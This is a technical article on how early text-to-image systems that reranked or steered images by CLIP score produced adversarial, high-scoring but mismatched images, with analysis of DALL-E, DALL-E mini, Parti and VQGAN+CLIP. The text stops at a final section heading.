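# Adversarial images from CLIP guidance and CLIP reranking in early text-to-image systems

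## CLIP, the score it gives, and three ways to push that score up

CLIP is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. CLIP's score, computed from the angle between the two vectors, indicates how well the image fits the text. OpenAI presented CLIP as a tool for recognizing what is in a picture, but other people soon used it to make pictures. In 2021 and 2022, many text-to-image systems, which produce an image from a written prompt, paired an image generator with CLIP. The generator supplied candidate images, and the systems used CLIP's score to decide which to keep or how to change them.

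This often worked well, but it also produced images that scored high without showing what the prompt asked for. Some had fine textures that mean nothing to a person. Others had the prompt's words written into the picture, which raises the score because CLIP learned to recognize some written text.

### How OpenAI trained CLIP

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes training CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text, in batches of 32,768 pairs. For each batch, the image network produced a vector for each image, the text network produced a vector for each text, and the training program compared every image vector with every text vector. Of these roughly 1.07 billion comparisons, only 32,768 were between an image and its own text.

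The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between an image vector $x$ and a text vector $y$:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. This cosine is the image's CLIP score for the text.

Training adjusts both networks so that matching pairs get high cosines and non-matching pairs get low ones. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write out the loss, the quantity that training makes small. With all vectors scaled to length 1, image number $i$ in a batch of $N$ contributes

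$$-\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right text among all $N$ texts in the batch. A symmetric term uses the probability of the right image for each text among all $N$ images, and the full loss averages the two terms.

The inverse of the temperature $\tau$, called the logit scale, multiplies every cosine before the exponential. CLIP learned this scale during training, but Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 to keep training stable. Liang and colleagues report a final temperature of 1/100, so the scale ended at the cap. With a scale of 100, two texts whose cosines with an image differ by $d$ get odds of $e^{100d}$ to 1. A difference of 0.01 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, 0.05 gives about 148 to 1, and 0.10 gives about 22,000 to 1. Cosines can in principle range from −1 to 1, but a gap of a few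 hundredths is enough for CLIP to choose between two texts with near-certainty.

The loss depends only on the differences between cosines in a batch. Adding the same constant to every cosine leaves every fraction unchanged, so training does not push the cosine of a good match towards 1. Every training image came from the web, and Radford and colleagues altered the images only by taking a random square crop, so the loss does not determine what score CLIP gives to a picture that nobody would have uploaded.

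### What counts as a high score

In practice a good match scores around 0.3. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) scored ten famous paintings against all ten titles. Each painting got between 0.27 and 0.33 for its own title and between 0.03 and 0.20 for the other nine. The open training set *LAION-400M* (2021) excludes image-text pairs that scored below 0.3, a cut-off its creators chose after looking at samples.

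Part of the reason is that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in two separate regions of the space, even for perfectly matched pairs. Liang and colleagues named this the modality gap and measured a distance of 0.82 between the centers of the two regions, on a sphere of radius 1. They attributed the gap to the random starting values of the two networks and said that training preserved it. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) disputes the role of the starting values and attributes the gap to the loss itself. In an experiment that started with no gap, training created one, and a linear classifier could then separate image vectors from text vectors perfectly. Under either explanation, much of the score range above 0.3 is unused.

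Scores from different CLIP models are on different scales. OpenAI trained CLIP in several sizes, including ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of how dataset builders filter with CLIP, reports that keeping the highest-scoring 30 percent of one large collection requires a cut-off of 0.281 with ViT-B/32 and 0.243 with ViT-L/14. A CLIP score of 0.28 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model computed it.

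CLIPScore, written as one word, is a particular rescaling of the CLIP score. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, defined it for a caption with text vector $c$ and an image with vector $v$ as

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\cdot\max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

Hessel and colleagues built CLIPScore to grade machine-written captions without first collecting human captions for comparison. The score multiplies the cosine similarity between CLIP's image and text embeddings by 2.5. In their data the raw cosines ran from about 0 to about 0.4 and were never negative, so the factor stretches the usual range to roughly 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.75, and anything above 0.4 becomes more than 1, which ordinary pairs hardly ever reach. They note that the factor suits only the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. Their tests graded captions for existing pictures, and none involved a picture that someone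 had optimized to score well.

### The generators, and a measure that ignores the prompt

The systems in question used different kinds of image generator, and the differences decide what CLIP's score can do to the output.

DALL-E, OpenAI's text-to-image model of early 2021, is an autoregressive transformer, which produces a sequence one element at a time, drawing each at random with probabilities that depend on the elements before it. It continues a text with 1,024 image tokens, each with 8,192 possible values, and a separate decoder turns the resulting 32 × 32 grid into pixels (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021, *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*).

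*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) describes a generative adversarial network, or GAN, as a game between two networks, in which a discriminator learns to tell real images from synthetic ones and a generator learns to make images that the discriminator cannot tell from real ones. After training, the generator turns a latent code, an array of numbers normally drawn at random, into an image. The GANs that people first combined with CLIP took no text, so the prompt affected the image only through the CLIP score.

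A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to real images during training. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many small steps.

Heusel and colleagues also introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which most papers of the period report. It passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through an image-recognition network called Inception, fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the features of each set, and measures the distance between the two distributions, with a lower distance being better. FID does not depend on the prompts, so a system could score well with good, varied photographs of the wrong things.

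### Adversarial images and Goodhart's law

An adversarial image here is one that a model scores as a match for a text but that people do not see as a match. *FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) uses the word this way for images with a high CLIP score but little relevance to the prompt.

In an extreme example, Freiberger and colleagues began with an image of random values and changed its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps, at each step raising the score for whichever of ten painting titles was then lowest. The result was unrecognizable to people, but it scored 0.54 or 0.55 for all ten titles, while the real *Mona Lisa* scored 0.32 for its own. They suggest that the modality gap limits how close real pictures can get to the text vectors, and that an image unlike any real picture may get closer. This began as a hypothesis, but they also found some support for it, since narrowing the gap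 made such images less effective. The experiment came after the main wave of CLIP-steered generators and wasn't an attempt to make a good picture, but it shows how far the score can rise without a recognizable image.

In its usual form, Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The CLIP score can be treated as the real fit between image and prompt plus an error. Among ordinary web images, the errors are small enough for the score to separate good matches from bad ones. But a procedure that searches for high scores gains as much from a large positive error as from a good fit, so it ends up with whichever is easier to find. Liu and colleagues give a similar warning that maximizing the CLIP score directly risks "overfitting". The severity of the problem depends on how hard the procedure searches and which images it can reach.

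### Selection, gradients on a code, gradients during denoising

The mildest procedure generates many finished images and keeps the one with the highest CLIP score. Ramesh and colleagues did this for DALL-E, keeping the best of 512. There is an exact limit on what such selection can do. Suppose a generator produces some image with probability $p$, and a fraction $P$ of its output scores no higher. For that image to win among $n$ draws, one of the $n$ has to be that image and the other $n-1$ have to score lower. Its new probability is therefore

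$$n\,P^{\,n-1}\,p$$

provided that ties are negligible. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves the corresponding formula for language models, but nothing in it depends on the output being text. Since $P$ is at most 1, selection multiplies the probability of any image by at most $n$. An adversarial image that turns up once in a million draws will be the pick of 512 at most about once in 2,000 tries. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound on the overall shift, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected images and the generator's ordinary output: at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$. For 512 draws that comes to 5.2, so the images that win are on (geometric) average no more than about 190 times likelier than before. Selection is still no protection against errors that the generator makes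 often. A flaw that raises the score and appears in one image out of 500 has every chance of winning.

The other procedures use gradients. CLIP's networks are differentiable, which means that one can calculate, for every pixel, how the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. If the generator $G$ is differentiable too, the calculation carries on back to the latent code $z$. One then shifts the code a little in the direction that raises the score $S$ for the prompt $T$, and repeats this some hundreds of times:

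$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z\,S(G(z),T)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The code can belong to a neural network, or it can be a list of drawing parameters, such as the positions and colors of brush strokes, as long as the program that draws them is differentiable.

With a diffusion model the gradient can act while the image is still forming. At each denoising step the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\Sigma$ for the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$, given the current one, $x_t$. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, write CLIP guidance as a shift of that mean:

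$$\hat\mu=\mu+\lambda\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(x_t)\cdot g(c)\big)$$

where $f$ and $g$ are CLIP's image and text networks, $c$ is the prompt and $\lambda$, the guidance scale, sets how strongly the score pulls. The diffusion model keeps pulling the other way, towards images like those it trained on, so a great deal depends on $\lambda$.

Some early systems fall in between. In *Generating Images from Caption and Vice Versa*, Galatolo, Cimino and Vaglini (2021) searched a GAN's latent codes with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the best codes and needs no gradients. Where the GAN's discriminator was available, they used it as a second objective to favor realistic images as well as high CLIP scores. Image quality fell when they dropped the discriminator, but they judged this by eye on a handful of examples, so the evidence is only suggestive.

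### Why gradients reach images that sampling does not

Selection can only choose among images the generator has sampled, and the generator samples images in proportion to their probability. The gradient formula for a latent code doesn't include that probability, so following the gradient can lead to a very unlikely image, as long as some code produces it.

BigGAN, a GAN that several of these systems used, takes 128 random numbers as part of its code. Suppose the score rises steadily along one direction in that 128-dimensional space, and an image with a very high score lies six standard deviations out. Random draws from a normal distribution get that far about once in a billion, while a gradient method can get there in a few dozen steps. Liu and colleagues clip each number to between −2 and 2, a common precaution with BigGAN, but clipping would not necessarily stop a gradient method from reaching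 that image. If the direction is spread evenly over all 128 numbers, each has to move by only about half a unit.

The same thing happens among pixels, on a larger scale. The ViT-B/32 model takes images of 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 numbers in total. If each number has a similar small influence on the score, nudging them all in the directions that raise it moves the score nearly 400 times as far as random nudges of the same size typically would (the square root of 150,528 is 388). The result may look like faint grain or an odd texture to a person. A generator that has learned from photographs would almost never produce that pattern by chance.

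It is harder to say how much a generator limits this. Freiberger and colleagues also ran a gradient-free search over the 7,056 numbers that feed the image decoder of Stable Diffusion, a later text-to-image model. After 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates each, the best image scored 0.32 to 0.38 on the ten titles, far below the 0.54 reached with gradients on unrestricted pixels. But the search both lacked gradients and was confined to what the decoder can draw, so the comparison doesn't show which restriction kept the score down. In another run, they used gradients on the pixels of an existing picture and limited how much each pixel could change. The scores of 0.45 to 0.49 suggest that gradients account for a fair part of the difference, although the limit was generous.

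## DALL-E: choosing the best of 512 images by CLIP score

OpenAI announced DALL-E in January 2021 and described it in a paper the next month. The system used CLIP only to select among finished images. Its generator never received a gradient from CLIP, so the system shows the effect of selection alone. Later that year, OpenAI researchers had people judge DALL-E's output with and without the selection step, a comparison missing from the original paper.

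### How the selection worked

Ramesh and colleagues trained the generator, a transformer with 12 billion parameters, on 250 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each caption, the generator produced 512 images, and the program kept the one with the highest CLIP score. Each image consisted of 1,024 tokens, so a single published image required sampling about half a million tokens.

OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), the post that announced the system on January 5, showed the top sixteenth of images by CLIP score in its interactive displays, 32 of 512 for each caption. OpenAI said that it had picked only the thumbnails and standalone images by hand, and that reranking "can have a dramatic impact on sample quality". It compared the procedure to the rejection sampling used with VQ-VAE-2, an earlier image generator.

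### FID and Inception Score

Ramesh and colleagues varied the number of candidates per caption and measured the results on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people. They used FID and the older Inception Score, which is high when the Inception network classifies each image confidently and the full set covers many classes. Both measures improved clearly up to 32 candidates and by smaller amounts beyond that.

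Neither measure takes the caption into account, so the curve can't show that the chosen images matched their captions better. It is some evidence that CLIP didn't give its highest scores to pictures full of meaningless texture. If it had, larger pools should have contained more of them, and FID would probably have got worse. FID may have improved because the captions came from the same collection as the reference photographs, so a picture that shows the captioned scene is more likely to resemble those photographs.

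DALL-E's FID on MS-COCO came within 2 points of the best earlier system's, although DALL-E had never trained on the MS-COCO captions. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, it was nearly 40 points behind the leading system, and choosing the best of 512 images did not close the gap. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that a general-purpose model does worse on specialized images.

### The vote against DF-GAN

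Ramesh and colleagues compared DALL-E with DF-GAN, a text-to-image GAN that had the best published FID and Inception Score on MS-COCO at the time. For each of 1,000 captions, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged one image from each system. The majority found DALL-E's image more realistic for 90.0 percent of the captions and a better match to the caption for 93.3 percent.

The 93.3 percent vote most likely compared DALL-E plus CLIP with DF-GAN alone. The paper's stated default is to show the best of 512 DALL-E samples, and its description of the vote includes no exception. Ramesh and colleagues mention no reranking for DF-GAN, though they could have done it, because CLIP can score images from any source. The vote therefore doesn't separate the transformer's contribution from that of the selection step.

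### People compare DALL-E with and without reranking

Nichol and colleagues at OpenAI compared their diffusion model, GLIDE, with DALL-E in a way that isolates the effect of reranking. Evaluators saw one image from each system and chose either the more photorealistic one or the better match for the caption. A tie counted as half a win for each system, and each percentage is based on 1,000 comparisons. GLIDE's images were not reranked in any of the tests.

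The evaluators did this at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the transformer samples tokens, and values below 1 make likely tokens even more likely. The percentages are GLIDE's win rates, so lower is better for DALL-E.

| DALL-E's images | Temperature | GLIDE wins on photorealism | GLIDE wins on caption match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reranked | 1.0 | 91% | 83% |
| Not reranked | 0.85 | 84% | 80% |
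| Reranked | 1.0 | 89% | 71% |
| Reranked | 0.85 | 87% | 69% |
| Reranked, with GLIDE's images blurred | 1.0 | 72% | 63% |
| Reranked, with GLIDE's images blurred | 0.85 | 66% | 61% |

On caption match, reranking cut GLIDE's win rate by 12 points at temperature 1.0 and by 11 points at 0.85. With 1,000 comparisons in each condition, the standard error of such a difference is just under 2 points, so these drops are very unlikely to be due to chance. On photorealism, GLIDE's win rate fell by 2 points at one temperature and rose by 3 at the other, and neither change is clearly distinguishable from noise.

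This is the best available evidence on DALL-E's reranking, and it is favorable. People agreed that the images with high CLIP scores fitted their captions better, which they would not have done if most of those images had been adversarial. But the votes measure an average, which can improve even if a minority of the selected images are bad. Nichol and colleagues don't give the number of candidates used for these rows. Elsewhere in the paper, they show DALL-E images that were the best of 256, and others from the top 16 of 512.

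The remaining rows help explain why reranking hardly improved realism. DALL-E's decoder reconstructs each picture from a heavily compressed grid of tokens, which leaves it slightly blurry. When Nichol and colleagues passed GLIDE's images through the same compression, GLIDE's win rate on photorealism dropped from 89 to 72 percent in one comparison and from 87 to 66 percent in another. Much of DALL-E's disadvantage therefore came from the decoder, and reranking could not remove it because every candidate came from that decoder. Lowering the temperature takes no extra computation and improved DALL-E's realism more than reranking did. Without any reranking, it reduced GLIDE's win rate from 91 to 84 percent.

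Blurring GLIDE's images also lowered its caption-match score by 8 points, so people's judgments of caption match depended partly on how good an image looked. Since reranking had no consistent effect on realism, however, its gain in caption match presumably came from what the images showed.

In the DF-GAN vote, a similar shift of 11 or 12 points would have reduced DALL-E's margin on caption match without reversing the result. Selection probably contributed little to DALL-E's 90.0 percent on realism. The size of the shift is a guess, because the opponents and voting rules differed.

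### How much the best of 512 can gain

The factor-of-$N$ bound on selection limits the damage, but it also limits the benefit, and a simple model gives an idea of how much.

Suppose that, for one caption, each image has a CLIP score $S$ and a true degree of match $M$. Measure both in standard deviations from the generator's average, and let them follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Then

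$$M=\rho S+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is everything about the match that the score misses. It is independent of $S$, so choosing the image with the highest score leaves its average at zero. The expected match of the chosen image is

$$E[M_{\text{chosen}}]=\rho\cdot E[\max(S_1,\dots,S_N)]$$

The expected maximum of 16 standard normal draws is 1.77, rising to 2.07 for 32 draws and 3.04 for 512. With a correlation of 0.3 between CLIP score and true image quality, the expected gains in quality are about 0.53, 0.62 and 0.91 standard deviations.

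In this model, choosing the best of 16 images gives more than half the improvement in caption match that choosing from 512 gives. Going from 32 to 512 takes sixteen times as many images and improves the match by another 0.29 standard deviations. This resembles the flattening that Ramesh and colleagues saw in FID and Inception Score, although those metrics don't measure caption match. With 512 images, the CLIP score rises by 3.04 standard deviations, more than three times the improvement in the match, and about one chosen image in six still matches its caption worse than the generator's average output does.

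The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, but the GLIDE votes allow a rough check. If the quality of the match has the same normal spread in both systems, an 83 percent win rate puts GLIDE's average 1.35 standard deviations ahead of DALL-E's without reranking, and 71 percent puts it 0.78 ahead with reranking. Reranking therefore raised DALL-E's average by 0.57 standard deviations. The same calculation at the lower temperature gives 0.49. With 256 or 512 candidates, gains of that size imply a correlation between 0.16 and 0.20. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because disagreement among the voters makes the spread look wider and the gain smaller than they are, so a correlation of 0.3 is not implausible.

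### Rare flaws, and the question of written words

The normal model leaves out an important possibility. It has no room for a rare kind of flaw that raises the score by a large amount. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the generator's images has such a flaw and that these images always outscore the others. A flawed image then wins whenever the pool contains at least one, which happens with probability

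$$1-(1-q)^N$$

If one image in 500 has a flaw, the chance that at least one candidate has it is 3 percent with 16 candidates, 6 percent with 32 and 64 percent with 512. A bigger pool improves the chosen image's match to the prompt on average, but it also makes it more likely that the pool contains an unusual image that gets the highest CLIP score.

A picture of a sign bearing a word from the caption could in principle have received a higher CLIP score than a picture of the thing itself. DALL-E could produce written words, and Ramesh and colleagues show a neon sign it drew with the requested word "backprop". They also avoided mirror-flipping images when training the transformer because some might contain text.

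It is unknown whether this happened. Ramesh and colleagues report no test of it, and the GLIDE votes aren't broken down by whether the pictures contain writing. It may have been uncommon on MS-COCO, because the captions describe ordinary scenes and DALL-E's compression sometimes lost or distorted small writing even when reconstructing a real photograph. Captions that mention a sign or label are harder to judge because the writing belongs in the picture. Anyone with the 512 candidates could easily test this by counting how many show legible words from the caption and checking whether those words are more common among the images that CLIP ranks first.

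### DALL-E mini and prompts about position and number

The practice soon spread beyond OpenAI. DALL-E mini, an open-source project, had the same general design as DALL-E but was much smaller. The version used for the experiments in Wu and Smith's *Composition and Deformance* (2023) had 0.4 billion parameters. Weights & Biases' *DALL-E Mini Explained* explains that CLIP was added because random sampling produces varied images of unequal quality, and CLIP scores can be used to pick the best. The developers used OpenAI's published CLIP model unchanged.

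Deiseroth, Schramowski and colleagues (2022), in *LOGICRANK*, tested this arrangement on prompts that demand precision. They generated 200 images with DALL-E mini for each of three prompts, such as "one red cube and one blue sphere right of it", and looked at the five that CLIP ranked highest. Some had the colors on the wrong shapes, and others had objects in the wrong position or the wrong number of objects.

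The problem is especially clear in one image from the pool for "two blue spheres and one red cube", which CLIP ranked first although it showed the wrong number of objects. When Deiseroth and colleagues scored this image against the other prompts, it got 0.39 for the red cube with a blue sphere to its right and 0.38 for a prompt with a blue cube and a red sphere. Both scores were higher than those of the images DALL-E mini had made for these prompts, including more accurate ones. They are also very high for ViT-L/14, the CLIP model used, which tends to give web images lower scores than ViT-B/32 does.

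The image is adversarial in the sense used here, but it looks ordinary. It shows cubes and spheres in roughly the right colors, and the CLIP score depends far more on whether those objects and colors are present than on how they are arranged.

That matters because the generators often made this kind of mistake. OpenAI had already reported in January 2021 that as captions named more objects, DALL-E tended to mix up which color belonged to which object, and its success rate fell sharply. If only a tenth of the images for a prompt have the colors on the right objects, and CLIP scores those images no higher than the rest, then about a tenth of the selected images will be right too, however many candidates there are, because selection only corrects errors that affect the score.

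Deiseroth and colleagues showed that the pools contained better images by ranking the same 200 with their own program, LogicRank. It runs an object detector on each picture, estimates the probability that each object has the required shape, color and position, and combines the estimates according to a logical rule written for the prompt. For "a blue sphere on top of a red cube", one picture got 1 for the sphere's shape, 0.95 for its color, 0.58 for the cube's shape, 0.83 for its color and 1 for the position. The product is 0.46. Long prompts would always score low if the program used the product alone, so for these five conditions it takes the fifth root, which is 0.86.

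LogicRank's top five images matched the description for all three prompts, so each pool held at least five correct images, and CLIP had ranked incorrect ones above some of them. For a fourth prompt, about a red cube above the larger of two or more blue spheres, DALL-E mini produced no usable images, so Deiseroth and colleagues reranked 1,500 images from the earlier prompt about two blue spheres. LogicRank again found five that matched, while CLIP still ranked the image with the wrong number of objects first.

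Deiseroth and colleagues tested only four prompts and themselves judged the top five images for each. They had also fine-tuned the detector on 1,000 synthetic scenes made to resemble DALL-E mini's pictures of simple shapes, which favored their method. LogicRank would be hard to extend to prompts that don't translate neatly into a rule. But the images CLIP ranked highest were visibly wrong, whether or not LogicRank is a good replacement.

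They offered two explanations. Generated images may contain artifacts that were absent from CLIP's training data, and a generator and a ranker trained on similar data may share the same gaps. A separate test suggests that the problem can occur without artifacts. Deiseroth and colleagues grouped real MS-COCO photographs by the number of dogs in them and scored each group with CLIP. Photographs whose dog count matched the prompt tended to score higher, but the groups' scores overlapped heavily, even with the best of several hand-written prompts.

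Wu and Smith similarly found that CLIP scores hardly changed when the words of a prompt were put in an order that made no sense. They gave DALL-E mini thousands of captions, news sentences and lines of poetry, along with versions in which they had reversed or shuffled the words. In every collection, the average CLIP score for images made from the altered text was within 2 percent of the average for the originals. They scored each image against the scrambled text that had produced it, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether CLIP would give a high score to an image paired with the wrong sentence.

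### Parti and smaller pools

Later systems that worked quite differently from DALL-E also used CLIP for selection. FuseDream used it to choose starting points for a gradient search, and Nichol and colleagues used it to pick the best of 64 edited images when they compared GLIDE with another editing method.

Parti, a Google model with up to 20 billion parameters that also generated images token by token, used the closest successor to DALL-E's procedure. By default, it sampled 16 images per prompt instead of DALL-E's 512 and ranked them with CoCa, a Google model that scores images and texts by comparing their vectors, much as CLIP does (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*). Parti also used classifier-free guidance, which significantly improved how well its images fitted difficult prompts, and Yu and colleagues described reranking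 as complementary to it.

Guidance already improved every image, so there was less reason to sample a large pool. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.3, 16 images give almost 60 percent of the gain from 512 with a thirty-second of the sampling compute, and a flaw that appears in one image out of 500 is rarely in the pool to be selected. A smaller pool doesn't help with mistakes that the ranker's score doesn't reflect. Yu and colleagues trained CoCa on the same data as Parti, so the worry about shared gaps applies here too.

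## VQGAN+CLIP: building an image by gradient steps on the CLIP score

OpenAI released CLIP but not DALL-E's generator, so people outside the company could score how well an image matched a text but had no comparable way to generate images from text. According to *Alien Dreams*, ML Berkeley's 2021 history of the art scene that followed, some of them found a substitute within a day. They took an image generator that accepts no text and used CLIP to steer its latent code towards the prompt.

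VQGAN+CLIP, public since April 2021, became a very popular program of this kind. It starts from random pixels and makes 400 small changes, each meant to raise the CLIP score. A gradient search like this optimizes the score harder than DALL-E's method of picking the best of 512 images.

### Big Sleep and CLIP-GLaSS

About two weeks after CLIP came out, Ryan Murdock, a cognitive neuroscience student who posted online as advadnoun, released Big Sleep, which combined CLIP with BigGAN. Murdock explained in Digital Trends' *The BigSleep A.I. is like Google Image Search* that the program gradually adjusts BigGAN's input until the image gets a high CLIP score. A 512 × 512 pixel image took about three minutes. The name refers to a film noir and to DeepDream, a 2015 program that altered pictures to activate chosen neurons in an image classifier.

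BigGAN's input code contains random numbers and 1,000 entries for the object classes it learned. None of those classes is a giraffe, but CLIP can still score how giraffe-like a picture is. In an example from AI Weirdness' *Searching for Bernie*, Big Sleep produced two-story-high heaps of giraffe-spotted dough for the prompt "a giraffe in the Great British Bakeoff".

Many runs failed completely. In the same set of trials, "Spiderman delivering pizza" began as something like a colorful emu, broke up into static, turned into a crude Spider-Man with a slice of pizza, and then went permanently white. AI Weirdness attributes such collapses to the search drifting to extreme values. The image for "Tyrannosaurus Rex with lasers" gained finer and finer texture but kept looking like a dog, presumably because the texture was raising the score. These are anecdotes without published scores, but the images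 resemble the adversarial textures that later work studied more carefully.

The documentation of *Big Sleep*, a packaged version of Murdock's program, also warns that the search often drifts into noise and offers two remedies. Users can limit how many of BigGAN's classes the search may mix, which makes runs more stable but narrows what they can depict. They can also have the program save the image with the highest CLIP score from the whole run, but this preserves a good image only if the noisy ones that follow score lower.

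CLIP-GLaSS, the genetic search by Galatolo and colleagues, appeared in early 2021. It took 500 rounds and 5 to 10 minutes per image. Some of its generators had been trained only on faces, only on cars or only on churches. When the search ran on the prompt "a blue car in the snow" without the discriminator's constraint, the face generator produced a man in the snow in a blue sweater, and the church generator produced a church with a blue blob shaped roughly like a car. The search had matched whichever parts of the prompt the generator could draw. Galatolo and colleagues concluded that the method needed a larger generator trained on more varied images.

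### From BigGAN to VQGAN

Researchers at Heidelberg University had published a suitable generator, VQGAN, in December 2020. Its encoder turns a picture into a grid of vectors, each describing a small patch. VQGAN then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of vectors learned in training. A decoder turns the result back into pixels, much as DALL-E's decoder does.

In the full VQGAN design, as in DALL-E, a transformer learns which codebook entries belong together. VQGAN+CLIP omits the transformer and uses CLIP's gradient to set the grid of entries. The decoder can draw varied local detail, but no part of the system has learned which arrangements of patches are likely to make a coherent scene. This probably explains many of the pictures' flaws.

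Sources disagree about who first thought of combining VQGAN with CLIP. In *VQGAN-CLIP*, Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) credit the idea to Katherine Crowson. They also acknowledge that Ryan Murdock developed a very similar technique at the same time but didn't release it, and they say he declined an invitation to be a coauthor. They cite two posts by Murdock from March 4 and 6, 2021, about a month before Crowson's method became public. Stochastic Labs' residency biography, *Ryan Murdock (Advadnoun)*, names Murdock as the originator.

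### The algorithm

Crowson and colleagues generate an image as follows:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values and encode it to get a starting latent code $z$. To edit an existing picture, start from that picture instead.
2. Replace each vector in $z$ with the nearest codebook entry, and decode the grid into an image.
3. Take many random crops of the image. Flip, shift, tilt and recolor them at random, and add random noise.
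4. Encode every altered crop with CLIP and measure its squared spherical distance to the prompt's text vector.
5. Average these distances, add a penalty on the size of the numbers in $z$, and calculate how the total would change with each of those numbers.
6. Change $z$ slightly to reduce the total, and go back to step 2.

The paper's experiments run this loop 400 times. They use Adam, a standard optimizer, with a learning rate of 0.15. Adam scales each number's step according to the recent size of its gradient.

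Step 2 blocks the gradient, because a tiny change to a vector usually leaves its nearest codebook entry the same. The usual solution, called a straight-through estimator, calculates the gradient at the codebook entry and applies it to the original vector as if no replacement had happened.

The spherical distance between two vectors is the angle between them. For $K$ altered crops with image vectors $x_k$, and a prompt with text vector $y$, CLIP's part of the loss is, up to a constant factor,

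$$L_{\text{CLIP}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k^2,\qquad \theta_k=\arccos\big(\cos(x_k,y)\big)$$

A smaller angle means a higher cosine, so reducing this loss raises the CLIP score. Squaring the angle gives badly matching crops slightly more weight. The loss has a slope of $-2\theta/\sin\theta$ with respect to the cosine, which is about −2.96 for a crop that scores 0.1 and −2.53 for one that scores 0.4. These slopes differ by only 17 percent, so the method comes close to maximizing the average CLIP score directly.

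The full loss adds a penalty on the squares of the $N$ numbers $Z_i$ in the latent code, known as an L2 penalty:

$$\text{Loss}=L_{\text{CLIP}}+\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i^2$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the penalty matters, and Crowson and colleagues reduce it slightly during a run. If the search settled completely, every number would satisfy

$$Z_i=-\frac{N}{2\alpha}\cdot\frac{\partial L_{\text{CLIP}}}{\partial Z_i}$$

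A number therefore stays far from zero only if shrinking it would noticeably worsen the match with the prompt.

BigGAN's codes are random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, so penalizing their squares would penalize improbable codes. VQGAN's codes don't follow that distribution, so the penalty here favors small numbers, not necessarily pictures that look natural.

### Why the program scores many crops

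Crowson and colleagues include step 3 because the gradient from a single image is "quite noisy", and averaging over many altered copies makes each gradient step steadier. Most of what matters in a picture survives a small shift or a change of color, while noise tied to the exact pixels tends to average out. If that noise were independent from copy to copy, using 32 copies would cut its typical size to about 18 percent of the single-copy level. The real reduction is smaller because crops of one image overlap.

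The same averaging weakens patterns that raise the score only in one exact position. FuseDream used it later in 2021 expressly as a defense against adversarial images, but Crowson and colleagues don't present it that way.

Sloan (2021), in *The cutouts*, reports finding the same few lines of cropping code in one text-to-image notebook after another. The code sets each crop's size by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, raising it to an adjustable power and scaling the result to lie between a minimum and a maximum. Crops tend to be smaller when the power is above 1 and larger when it is below 1.

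The program compares every crop with the whole prompt, even when a crop misses the main object. Crowson and colleagues say that such misses cause no trouble in practice, but they can affect the score. Suppose that crops containing a cathedral score 0.35 and the others score 0.20. If half the crops miss the cathedral, the average is 0.275, and adding a second cathedral in the empty half would raise it to 0.35. Repeating the subject can therefore improve the score, and duplicated objects were one of the faults that Crowson and colleagues had to deal with.

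### What the remedies did

Without restraints, the pictures lacked overall structure. Augmentation helped, but patches of unwanted texture often remained, and Crowson and colleagues introduced the L2 penalty to remove them. They compared images made with and without each remedy:

| Fault | Remedy | Prompts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Muddled images, patches of texture, little structure | L2 penalty on the latent code | Four, including "a watercolor painting of the universal library" |
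| Clutter and duplicated objects | Random affine changes (shifts, rotations, scaling and slants) | "a child's drawing of a cathedral" |
| Inconsistent three-dimensional geometry | Random changes of perspective | "the universal library, rendered in the Unreal Engine" |
| Foreground that runs into the background | Random noise | "a cityscape at night, rendered in the 8k resolution" |

The comparison for the L2 penalty also includes an older version of the program, which kept probabilities over the codebook entries for each grid position. It was too slow for interactive use and tended to settle on particular entries before a penalty could have any effect. Crowson and colleagues judged that the new version with the penalty produced finer details than either the old version or the new version without it.

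This evidence is thin because Crowson and colleagues tested each augmentation on a single prompt and used different prompts for different augmentations, so the pictures can't show which one matters most. They published no ratings for these comparisons and didn't test flips or color changes separately. The images made with all the augmentations together may well be better, but it is uncertain whether noise in particular separates foreground from background, because two runs from different random starts can also differ in that way.

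### Higher scores and longer runs

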